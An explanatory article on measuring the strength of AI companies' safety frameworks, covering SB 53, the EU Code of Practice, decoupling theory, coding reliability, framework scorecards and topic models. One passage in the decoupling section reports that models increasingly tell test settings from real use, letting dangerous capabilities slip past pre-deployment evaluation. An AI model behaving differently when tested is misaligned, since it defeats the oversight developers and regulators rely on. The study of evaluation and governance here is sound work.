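# Can automated text analysis tell substantive AI safety commitments from symbolic ones?

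## AI safety commitments and the problem of symbolic promises

AI safety commitments are public statements in which companies or governments promise to follow practices intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A company might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to withhold the model if the danger is too great. Such statements have multiplied since 2023, and they range from one-line pledges to policies of twenty pages or more. Researchers increasingly compare them using automated text analysis, which is any method in which a program counts, sorts or scores passages of writing. But a promise can change what an organisation does or only improve how it looks, and the two kinds may be hard to tell apart from the text alone.

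### The documents

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made an early set of commitments at the White House in July 2023, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight voluntary commitments, some firmer than others. The companies commit to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, or to add AI systems to their existing bug-bounty programmes, and anyone can check whether a bounty exists. But they promise only to "work toward" sharing information about risks. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any on the market at the time. Outside researchers have since scored how far the companies kept their commitments.

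In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, where "frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a public archive of AI laws and policies, each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework explaining how it would test for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If signatories could not keep the risk below those thresholds, they undertook, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Governments at the same summit committed to much less. In the opening of their statement, which appears in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries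 attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders affirm a "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue", which specifies no task or date.

By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in *International AI Safety Report* that the number had more than doubled within the year. METR found that all twelve frameworks describe deployment safeguards and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

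Counting which elements are present is one of the simplest ways to compare texts, but it can miss differences in how firmly companies commit. METR counts both Meta and xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. Meta writes that it "will stop development" at its highest threshold if it cannot reduce the risk, while xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

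Legislators took up AI safety after the companies did. By June 2026, measures in the United States alone included laws or bills in California, New York and Illinois, a White House executive order and a draft federal bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a stated step if a model reaches some level of danger. Meta's clause, as METR quoted it in December 2025, is a clear example. If a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold and cannot be mitigated", Meta says "we will stop development" and commits to applying a listed set of measures. The clause has a trigger, an actor ("we"), a duty ("will") and a consequence that leaves little to interpretation.

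The trigger leaves Meta more discretion. The clause does not specify who assesses the model or how hard Meta must try before it concludes that mitigation has failed. Meta defines the threshold by whether the model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe, so a model that helps no more than a rival's product arguably never reaches it. An outsider would also struggle to find out whether the assessment had taken place.

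OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a similar structure. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce that risk enough. But the finding that a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A program that looks for conditionals and firm verbs would rate both clauses as strict, although only the second half of each is.

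### Why the wording now matters in law

Until California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment. Now a large developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The law applies in full to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on their websites, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may black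 out passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define "material modification", which in practice leaves the developer to decide first which changes need explaining. Legislators also dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

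SB 53 is interesting for text analysis because it fixes ten topics but leaves the content to the developer. A developer that writes "we will run this test before every release" can break the law by skipping the test, but could hardly do so if it had written "we may run this test". The wording therefore has legal consequences, which gives lawyers a reason to soften it.

The European Union took a different approach with its optional General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign as one way of showing that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, commits signatories to create a framework, implement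 it and keep it current. Every update, material or not, needs a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Signatories must also assess the framework at least every twelve months, and the assessment must cover any times they failed to follow it and why.

Most of this goes to the regulator, though. Signatories give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of approving it internally. They have to publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. An outside researcher will find more complete frameworks under the Californian rule, but the AI Office may hold the fuller record of revisions.

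Some developers have responded by keeping two documents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under Californian law and its public summary under the EU Code, while OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Anyone measuring a company's commitments has to choose which document to analyse, and breaking the same commitment may lead to a fine under only one of them.

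### Decoupling

Sociologists were studying the gap between policy and practice long before AI companies made safety commitments. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as the proper way to run a school, a hospital or a firm. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. When the official rules interfere with the work, an organisation can keep the rules on paper while staff do what the job seems to need and nobody inspects too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It need not involve fraud, since the people concerned may sincerely assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

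Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries the rule out, often at considerable expense, but the practice has little connection with the goal. They argued that means–ends decoupling was becoming more common as outsiders demanded more accountability, because organisations under scrutiny implement their policies, including ones that achieve little.

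Both forms of decoupling apply readily to AI. Policy–practice decoupling occurs when a developer promises to test every model before release and then skips the test. Another developer might run every test and still miss the danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. SB 53 offers some remedy against a developer that skips its tests, but much less against one that faithfully follows a framework whose tests do not work.

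### Substantive, symbolic and binding

A substantive commitment changes what an organisation does, while a symbolic one serves the organisation's image without changing its conduct. Binding wording is a property of the text alone. It leaves the author little discretion by setting out a clear duty, who must act, what triggers the duty, a consequence, and an outcome that someone can check. An organisation can leave its conduct unchanged after making a bindingly worded commitment, or change it because of a loosely worded one.

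| | The organisation acts on it | The organisation does not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong wording** | Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards above a set capability level; the company switches them on in May 2025 | Anthropic's policy calls for tests with a sixfold safety buffer; in one domain the company does not design its tests to establish one |
| **Weak wording** | Anthropic lists safety goals that it says are not hard commitments; within about five weeks it reports meeting two | A company writes that it "may consult outside experts" and never does (an invented case) |

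All three real cases come from Anthropic and rest on its own account. Anthropic reported switching on the safeguards. It disclosed the missing buffer in a review of the policy's first year, published in October 2024 on the page where it logs each version. The same review records that one round of evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and its remedies included extending the interval to six months and making the policy more flexible. Outsiders can discuss the lapses only because the original policy contained numbers. Under a vaguer policy, Anthropic would have had no breaches to admit, so ranking companies by admitted breaches would penalize those that wrote the most precise commitments.

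A company can also act on a promise that isn't substantive. If Anthropic would have added the safeguards anyway, its commitment changed nothing, even though the company kept it. Judging this requires some idea of what the company would have done without the commitment.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy shows that a policy's wording can change while the company's conduct stays the same. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 dropped this pledge while existing safeguards stayed in place. A good measure of binding wording should therefore fall sharply at that revision, even though a check on the safeguards then in use would show no decline. The old pledge was also weaker than many readers believed, since a footnote allowed Anthropic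 to lower its safeguards if a competitor pressed ahead without equivalent ones. Software that scores sentences one at a time would miss the footnote's effect on the main text.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They concluded that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company will not follow. But they also thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release unacceptably risky models, because with the pledge in place such a release would have done more damage to its reputation. If so, strong wording can affect a company's conduct even when few people expect the company to follow it exactly.

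### Agreement between coders, and accuracy

Before anyone can compare commitments by the strength of their wording, someone has to label them, and different people should arrive at much the same labels. That is reliability. Suppose two readers label ten sentences as binding or not binding. Both call one sentence binding, both call seven not binding, and they split on two. They agree 80% of the time, but two careless readers who wrote "not binding" almost everywhere could do as well. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

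alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.20. The readers' twenty labels comprise four "binding" and sixteen "not binding", and two labels drawn at random from these differ with probability 2 × (4/20) × (16/19), about 0.34. Alpha is therefore about 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the readers had agreed on four binding and four non-binding sentences and split on two, the same 80% agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.62. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on values of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values down to about 0.67. High agreement does not establish that the labels are valid, meaning that they capture the concept. Two readers who mark every "will" as binding would agree perfectly and often be wrong.

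The usual way to test software is to compare its labels with a gold standard, a set of texts that qualified people have labelled. Suppose 20 of a framework's 100 sentences are binding, and a program flags 25 sentences, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that are binding, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of binding sentences that it flagged, is 15/20, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Plain accuracy overstates how well the program finds commitments, because the program labels 85 of the 100 sentences correctly, but one that flagged nothing would still label 80 correctly.

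Researchers can determine whether software can measure how binding a commitment's wording is by comparing its labels with those of qualified readers. Whether the wording predicts what the organisation will do is a separate question, since a program could reach an F1 score of 1 on a framework that its developer has ignored since publication. The evidence on that second question lies outside the text, in test records, release decisions and the safeguards actually running.

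## Defining a substantive commitment so that it can be coded

Coders need a shared definition of a "substantive safety commitment" to build a gold standard, because people use the term differently. One reader might take it to mean a strict promise, and another a promise the company will probably keep. Someone who works on biological weapons might care only whether the promised tests would catch anything. Coders who start from different definitions will disagree about many clauses, and more practice with the labels won't resolve that.

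### From a concept to a score

Political scientists have had the same trouble with democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything that people associate with a term. For "substantive safety commitment", this includes strictness, sincerity, cost to the company, the chance that the company keeps its word, and the effect on the danger. The systematized concept is the particular version that a researcher chooses, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures that apply the definition to cases, such as a codebook rule that "will" marks a firm duty and "may" a discretionary one. Scores are the results, such as a clause coded as firm or a framework with 40% of its commitments coded as non-specific.

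On this account, a measurement is valid when a reader can sensibly interpret the scores in terms of the systematized concept. Since a substantive commitment is one that changes conduct, no indicator drawn from the document alone can score it. A coder can score the text for binding wording, and the result should be labelled as a measure of binding wording.

Adcock and Collier also separate disputes about measurement from disputes about concepts. They imagine a researcher who gives Mexico before 2000 a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy. A critic might think the score misapplies the researcher's definition, which is a complaint about measurement, or might want a different definition. Critics of a high score for Meta's promise to stop development could make either kind of objection. Those who say Meta would never really stop are arguing for a different concept, while those who point to the narrow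 "uniquely enable" trigger have found something the codebook fails to account for.

Scoring cases sometimes exposes a gap in the definition. Several governments in Central and South America counted as democratic under procedural definitions because they had won elections, although the military still controlled some areas of policy. Scholars therefore added a requirement that the elected government have real power to rule. Adcock and Collier call such a change a "friendly amendment" because it serves the original idea. The definition of binding wording needs a similar amendment to deal with exemptions. A coder who read Anthropic's old pledge to pause but missed the footnote that weakened it would have scored it too high. A sensible amendment would count a commitment as binding only after the coder has checked the rest of the document for exemptions.

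### The dimensions of binding wording

A single score for "bindingness" would mix up several properties, so it helps to ask about them one at a time.

| Dimension | What the coder asks | Firm wording | Loose wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obligation strength** | Does the clause require the action or only permit it? | "will", "must" | "may", "aim to", "as appropriate" |
| **Scope** | Which models, risks and stages does it cover? | every model, including those in internal use | "relevant models" |
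| **Trigger or threshold** | What sets off the duty, and would two observers agree that it had happened? | a test score, a date, an amount of computing | "meaningful uplift" |
| **Responsible actor** | Who has to act or decide? | a named post or committee | "we", or nobody |
| **Disclosure** | What must the company reveal, to whom and when? | results published within 30 days | "may share findings" |
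| **Consequence** | What follows if the model crosses the threshold? | development stops | "consider further mitigations" |
| **Outside verification** | Who outside the company checks? | a yearly external audit | outside input "where relevant" |

The question about two observers comes from British government guidance. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that the guidance recommends thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. OpenAI's early phrase for help with weapons, "meaningfully improved assistance", fails this test because reasonable people could disagree about what is meaningful.

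Scholars of international law and politics had already worked out a shorter list. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is the authority the parties give to third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rule. Each is a matter of degree. Obligation, for instance, ranges from unconditional duties, through escape clauses and exhortation ("endeavor", "seek to promote"), to an explicit statement that the text is not binding. The dimensions also vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority, whereas the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately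 precise and explicitly not binding.

Scope, trigger and responsible actor are all aspects of precision, and outside verification is a modest form of delegation. Strength of wording corresponds less closely to obligation, because Abbott and colleagues mean legal obligation. By that standard, a voluntary framework scores low even if it uses the word "will" often, and SB 53 raised the score of every framework it covers without any change to the text. It makes sense to record legal status once for each document and the strength of the wording for each clause.

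Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition of "legalized" because including it would make it impossible to ask whether more legalized rules lead to better compliance. Researchers studying whether binding wording predicts conduct have the same reason to keep conduct out of their coding.

They also leave out how demanding a rule is. A developer could make a binding promise to stop work on any model that scores above 99% on a bioweapons test, and the promise would be nearly worthless. A precise rule can also be less demanding than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below that. These drivers would go slower under the vague rule than under a precise limit of 55.

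AI frameworks have this problem too. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. The company used things it could observe, such as test results, to assign each model a safety level, which stood for a risk that nobody can observe directly. Kasirzadeh found six weaknesses in the instrument, three of which concern dangers it could miss: harm from several models together, harm with indirect causes, and whatever red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out bad behaviour) fails to find.

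The other three bear directly on coding. Anthropic defined a catastrophe with figures, such as thousands of deaths, but gave no rigorous justification for them, and Kasirzadeh warns that a developer could argue for a higher figure to keep its models in a lower category. The upper safety levels had no full definition, so a firm duty attached to them would not have required anything specific. Anthropic also classified its own models, and there was no adequate mechanism for holding it responsible if it placed one too low. A coder who looked only for numbers and firm duties would have given the policy credit on all three points.

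Each dimension should be scored separately, because a high score on one can accompany a low score on another, and a total would hide the difference. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision indicates a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation. Conversely, a company might promise to stop if an outside panel judged the risk "unacceptable". The threshold would be vague, but the company would have little discretion because the panel would decide what the word meant.

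### Choosing what to count

Percentages depend on what the coder counts as one item. Here is an invented passage: "We will test each model for biological and cyber risks before release and report the results to our board. We may consult outside experts. We aim to improve our methods over time." Suppose the coder treats the promises to test and to report as specific and the other two as non-specific. The cheap talk index, which is the share of commitments that are non-specific, is then two-thirds if each sentence counts as one commitment and one-half if each promise does.

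The index depends on how the coder divides the paragraph into items, even though the company's promises stay the same. If each sentence is one item, the index is 2/3, or 67%. Splitting the opening sentence into a duty to test and a duty to report gives 2/4, or 50%. Also counting the biological and cyber tests separately gives 2/5, or 40%. If the coder treats the whole paragraph as one item, and calls it specific if any part of it is, the index is 0%.

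Sentences are the easiest unit for software, but one sentence can contain several duties, or only part of a duty whose condition is in the previous sentence. Paragraphs usually keep conditions and duties together, but they also mix firm promises with loose ones. Whole documents are the right unit for coding legal status and exemptions in footnotes. The single commitment (one actor, one action and its conditions) comes closest to the concept. Coders must agree on where each commitment begins and ends before they can agree on its label, so they need a written rule for splitting text into commitments.

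Researchers should publish counts alongside percentages. If a company makes five commitments and four are specific, its cheap talk index is 20%. If another company makes 100 commitments and 60 are specific, its index is 40%, which looks worse even though it has made fifteen times as many specific commitments.

### How experts have scored frameworks by hand

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to grade companies' frameworks when only four companies had published them. The rubric has seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. These are broken down into more concrete indicators, 21 in all. Graders give each criterion a mark from A, the gold standard, to F. The paper illustrates the scheme with five hypothetical frameworks and does not grade any real ones.

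Much of the rubric depends on information outside the text. Graders have to judge whether the company has the necessary skills, whether it gives the work enough money and time, and whether the product team can interfere with the staff responsible. The authors suggest three ways of grading: surveys of independent experts, Delphi studies (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again) and audits. Only the auditors would see confidential documents and interview key staff.

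Besides strictness, the rubric grades how feasible the commitments are, so a company could lose marks for promising more than it can do. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, that the six grades may be difficult to tell apart, and that the criteria probably don't matter equally, although the rubric gives them no weights. They advise against a single overall score because they think it would lose important nuances.

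In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI did produce a single score for each of twelve companies' frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria in four groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and the thresholds that follow from that. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them.

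| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
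| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| **Median** | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Anthropic's figures are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and not for the 2026 rewrite.

The unit of coding here is one company on one criterion, so 12 companies and 65 criteria give 780 scores. A company can't change its result by splitting a promise in two, because the number of criteria is fixed. Each score takes one of seven values: 0% if the company never mentions the criterion, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than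 firm commitments.

The four groups count equally, and the team set the weights within each group by its own judgement of importance. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short makes up 20% of a subgroup that is 65% of its group, so it contributes 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.25%, of the overall score. A board committee that oversees risk decisions contributes 2.5%. Readers who regard halting as the central part of an if-then commitment would set those two weights further apart. The weights can also change the ranking, since OpenAI would overtake Anthropic by about 32% to 31% if risk identification and risk analysis counted double.

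One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team continued until few disagreements remained. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for every score, more than 100,000 words in all, so anyone can challenge a particular judgement. But this procedure can't measure how often people working separately would have agreed, and coders of corporate climate reports have found specificity hard to agree on. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

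The frameworks shared some large gaps. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. None came close to giving a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The median score on measures against loss of control over AI systems was 6%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

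These results are harsher than METR's count of elements because a company gets little credit just for raising a subject. METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting, and only four got that much. Those four include Meta, which clearly commits to stopping but sets a narrow trigger, and xAI, which writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. A firm commitment with a narrow trigger therefore got the same score as a discretionary one. Scoring obligation and trigger separately would have distinguished them.

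Stelling and colleagues also caution that they score whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could score well on thresholds that are set too high to catch a dangerous model. Their ranking differs from those of assessors who look at more than frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of broader safety practice, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead.

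### Is it fair to borrow standards from aviation?

The 65 criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Campos also co-wrote the scoring study. An AI company could fairly object that those industries have had decades to improve, largely by learning from accidents, and that a top score of 34% makes the whole AI field look negligent by a standard that nobody in it could yet meet.

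This objection is partly right. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and found the standards mature but often abstract. The standards weren't designed for frontier AI, and the International Organization for Standardization reviews its own only every five years. Some frameworks also include measures that the general standards rarely cover, such as third-party stress tests and channels for reporting serious incidents. A scorer who used only the standards would miss these. But Ziosi and colleagues also found that the frameworks often don't state basic matters, including what counts as a risk and why a threshold is set where it is. Several of them are from SaferAI, so their study isn't entirely independent of that organization.

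Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They answer the objection better with a comparison that doesn't depend on aviation for its top mark. They combined the highest score that any company had achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54%, three times the median. The ceiling for governance is 75%, against a median of 20%. Setting up an internal audit doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, so the low governance scores are hard to blame on the benchmark. The companies' objection is much stronger for risk analysis and evaluation, where the ceiling is only 39% and good methods may not exist yet.

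The peer ceiling may still overstate what is achievable, because no company has shown that it can do all of these things at once. Also, on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the leading five developers, and such companies may find it easier to promise precautions they are unlikely to need soon.

The same score can also mean different things in different companies. Adcock and Collier describe a study of political participation that counted party membership in four countries but campaign work in the United States, where membership means something different. A dedicated risk officer might be a good sign of clear responsibility at a company that makes only AI models, while Microsoft or Google might assign the same job to an existing corporate body. Coders can allow for this by writing down what counts as equivalent before they start scoring. The objection is much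 weaker for binding wording, since coders can tell "will" from "may" without a standard from aviation.

### One clause, coded twice

A strict version of an invented clause might read, "Before we use or release any model, the Chief Safety Officer will have an independent laboratory run our biological-risk tests. If the model completes more than 20% of the tasks, we will withhold it and publish the result within 30 days." A loose version might read, "Where appropriate, we may work with external partners to assess relevant models for biological risk. If we identify meaningful uplift, we may consider further safeguards and share our findings."

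| Dimension | Strict version | Loose version | What the page leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obligation strength** | firm ("will") | discretionary ("may", "where appropriate") | whether staff treat the clause as binding |
| **Scope** | any model, used or released | "relevant models", undefined | whether the company counts an update as a new model |
| **Trigger or threshold** | more than 20% of tasks | "meaningful uplift" | whether a model at 19% is safe |
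| **Responsible actor** | Chief Safety Officer | "we" | whether the officer can overrule the product team |
| **Disclosure** | result published within 30 days | optional, with no audience or date | whether the published result is complete |
| **Consequence** | the company withholds the model | "consider further safeguards" | whether the company would accept the cost |
| **Outside verification** | independent laboratory runs the tests | optional "external partners" | whether the laboratory is independent and has full access |

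A coder can tell from the text what the company promises on all seven dimensions. The sentence itself is usually enough to identify the obligation and actor, while scope and trigger often depend on definitions elsewhere in the document. Filling in the right-hand column requires other evidence, such as test records, contracts or interviews, which better software wouldn't replace. A coder should notice that even the strict version requires the company to publish results only for models that cross the threshold.

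Real revisions are messier. Stelling and colleagues quote a change that Google DeepMind made to its rule on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. In version 2.0 of its framework, the safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and changes to the company's threat models. In version 3.0, it "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The obligation has plainly weakened, but neither passage has a named actor, a promise to publish or a consequence if the argument no longer holds.

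The looser version, however, appears to have a better trigger, because it contains a condition and the older one doesn't. A codebook that gave credit for any "if" would therefore understate how much the commitment had weakened. Asking whether two observers would agree that the condition had been met avoids this mistake, since they could easily disagree about whether an update was necessary.

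## Topic models: measuring what a document talks about

Coding companies' frameworks by hand is slow, and the companies keep revising them. A topic model needs neither a codebook nor labelled examples. It sorts the words or passages in a collection into recurring themes not specified in advance. Researchers have mostly run topic models on national strategies, guidelines and laws to see which subjects get the most attention.

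### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the best-known topic model, usually shortened to LDA. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over words. A topic about testing would give high probabilities to "evaluation" and "benchmark", while one about security would favour "weights" and "access". A document is a mixture of topics, perhaps 70% testing and 30% security. LDA rests on a simplified story about how someone might produce a document:

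1. Draw the document's mixture of topics, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to one.
2. For each word position, pick a topic at random according to those shares.
3. Pick a word at random from that topic's distribution.

Nobody writes this way, but software can run the story in reverse. Given the actual words, it searches for the topics and mixtures that would make those words most probable. With k topics, the probability that a given position holds the word w is

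p(w | θ, β) = θ₁β₁(w) + θ₂β₂(w) + … + θₖβₖ(w)

where θᵢ is topic i's share of the document and βᵢ(w) is the probability of w within topic i. If "threshold" has a probability of 0.04 in the testing topic and 0.01 in the security topic, its probability in the 70/30 document is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.031. For a whole document of N words, LDA multiplies these probabilities together and averages over all the mixtures the document might have had:

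p(w₁, …, w_N | α, β) = ∫ p(θ | α) ∏ₙ [ Σᵢ θᵢβᵢ(wₙ) ] dθ

Here α sets which mixtures are likely before anyone looks at the words.

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so shuffling a framework's words doesn't change its probability. This is the "bag-of-words" assumption. Blei and colleagues call it a major simplification and justify it mainly by the efficient computation it allows. They also note that one could build similar models from longer units, such as short phrases or paragraphs.

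The researcher has to choose the number of topics, k, beforehand, and the software returns numbered but unnamed lists of words. Blei and colleagues called the lists "topics" to help intuition, but added in a footnote that "we make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their usefulness for representing probabilities of words. Later users have often made stronger claims about what the topics represent.

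### Structural topic models and BERTopic

In LDA, every document's mixture comes from the same Dirichlet distribution. Structural topic models, which Margaret Roberts and colleagues developed in the 2010s, let the expected mixture depend on covariates, which are facts about the document such as its author, date or legal status. For document d, the model draws values from a distribution centred on X_dγ and converts them into topic shares that add up to one. X_d lists the document's covariates, and γ holds coefficients that the model estimates much as a regression does. A researcher could use this to estimate whether frameworks written after SB 53 took effect give more space to incident reporting. Covariates can also change the word probabilities within a topic, which helps if one company writes "halt" where another writes "pause".

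BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022, works on passages instead of single words:

1. **Embed.** A language model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages used in similar ways lie close together. In *Examining the Representation of Youth in the US Policy Documents* (2025), each list has 768 numbers.
2. **Reduce.** A second program compresses each list to a handful of numbers while trying to keep neighbouring passages together.
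3. **Cluster.** A third program groups passages that lie close to one another. The usual choice leaves passages that fit nowhere as outliers.
4. **Label.** The software pools the passages in each cluster and picks out the words that are most distinctive of it.

The last step weights each word in a cluster by f × log(1 + A/F), where f is how often the word occurs in that cluster, F is how often it occurs in all clusters together, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose clusters average 1,000 words and one of them contains "biological" and "will" ten times each. If "biological" occurs 20 times in the whole collection and "will" occurs 200 times, their weights are about 39 and 18. Giving "biological" more weight is sensible for naming a subject, but the formula also reduces the weight of the common verbs that distinguish a duty from an option.

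### What topic models have found in AI policy

*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) summarises some of the earlier work. Papadopoulos and Charalabidis (2020) ran LDA on 12 national AI strategies and grouped them by topic to infer each government's priorities. These strategies were among the first governments published, and they focused on leadership and innovation. Wang and colleagues (2025) used a structural topic model to compare policies from China, the EU and the United States, and found that their priorities differed significantly.

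Other researchers have used simpler relatives of topic models. Tjondronegoro (2024), in *Strategic AI Governance*, analyzed 14 national strategies with Leximancer, a program that maps which concepts occur near each other, and found "data" to be the central theme. The strategies ranged from 28 pages for China to 154 for France, so a long one could easily dominate a raw count. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, scored words in six Gulf countries' strategies by how frequent they were in one document and how rare in the others. They counted every instance of a term, whether in a title, a factual statement or a statement of what ought to happen. Their conclusion that the Gulf states prefer "soft regulation" to binding rules could not have come from counts of that kind.

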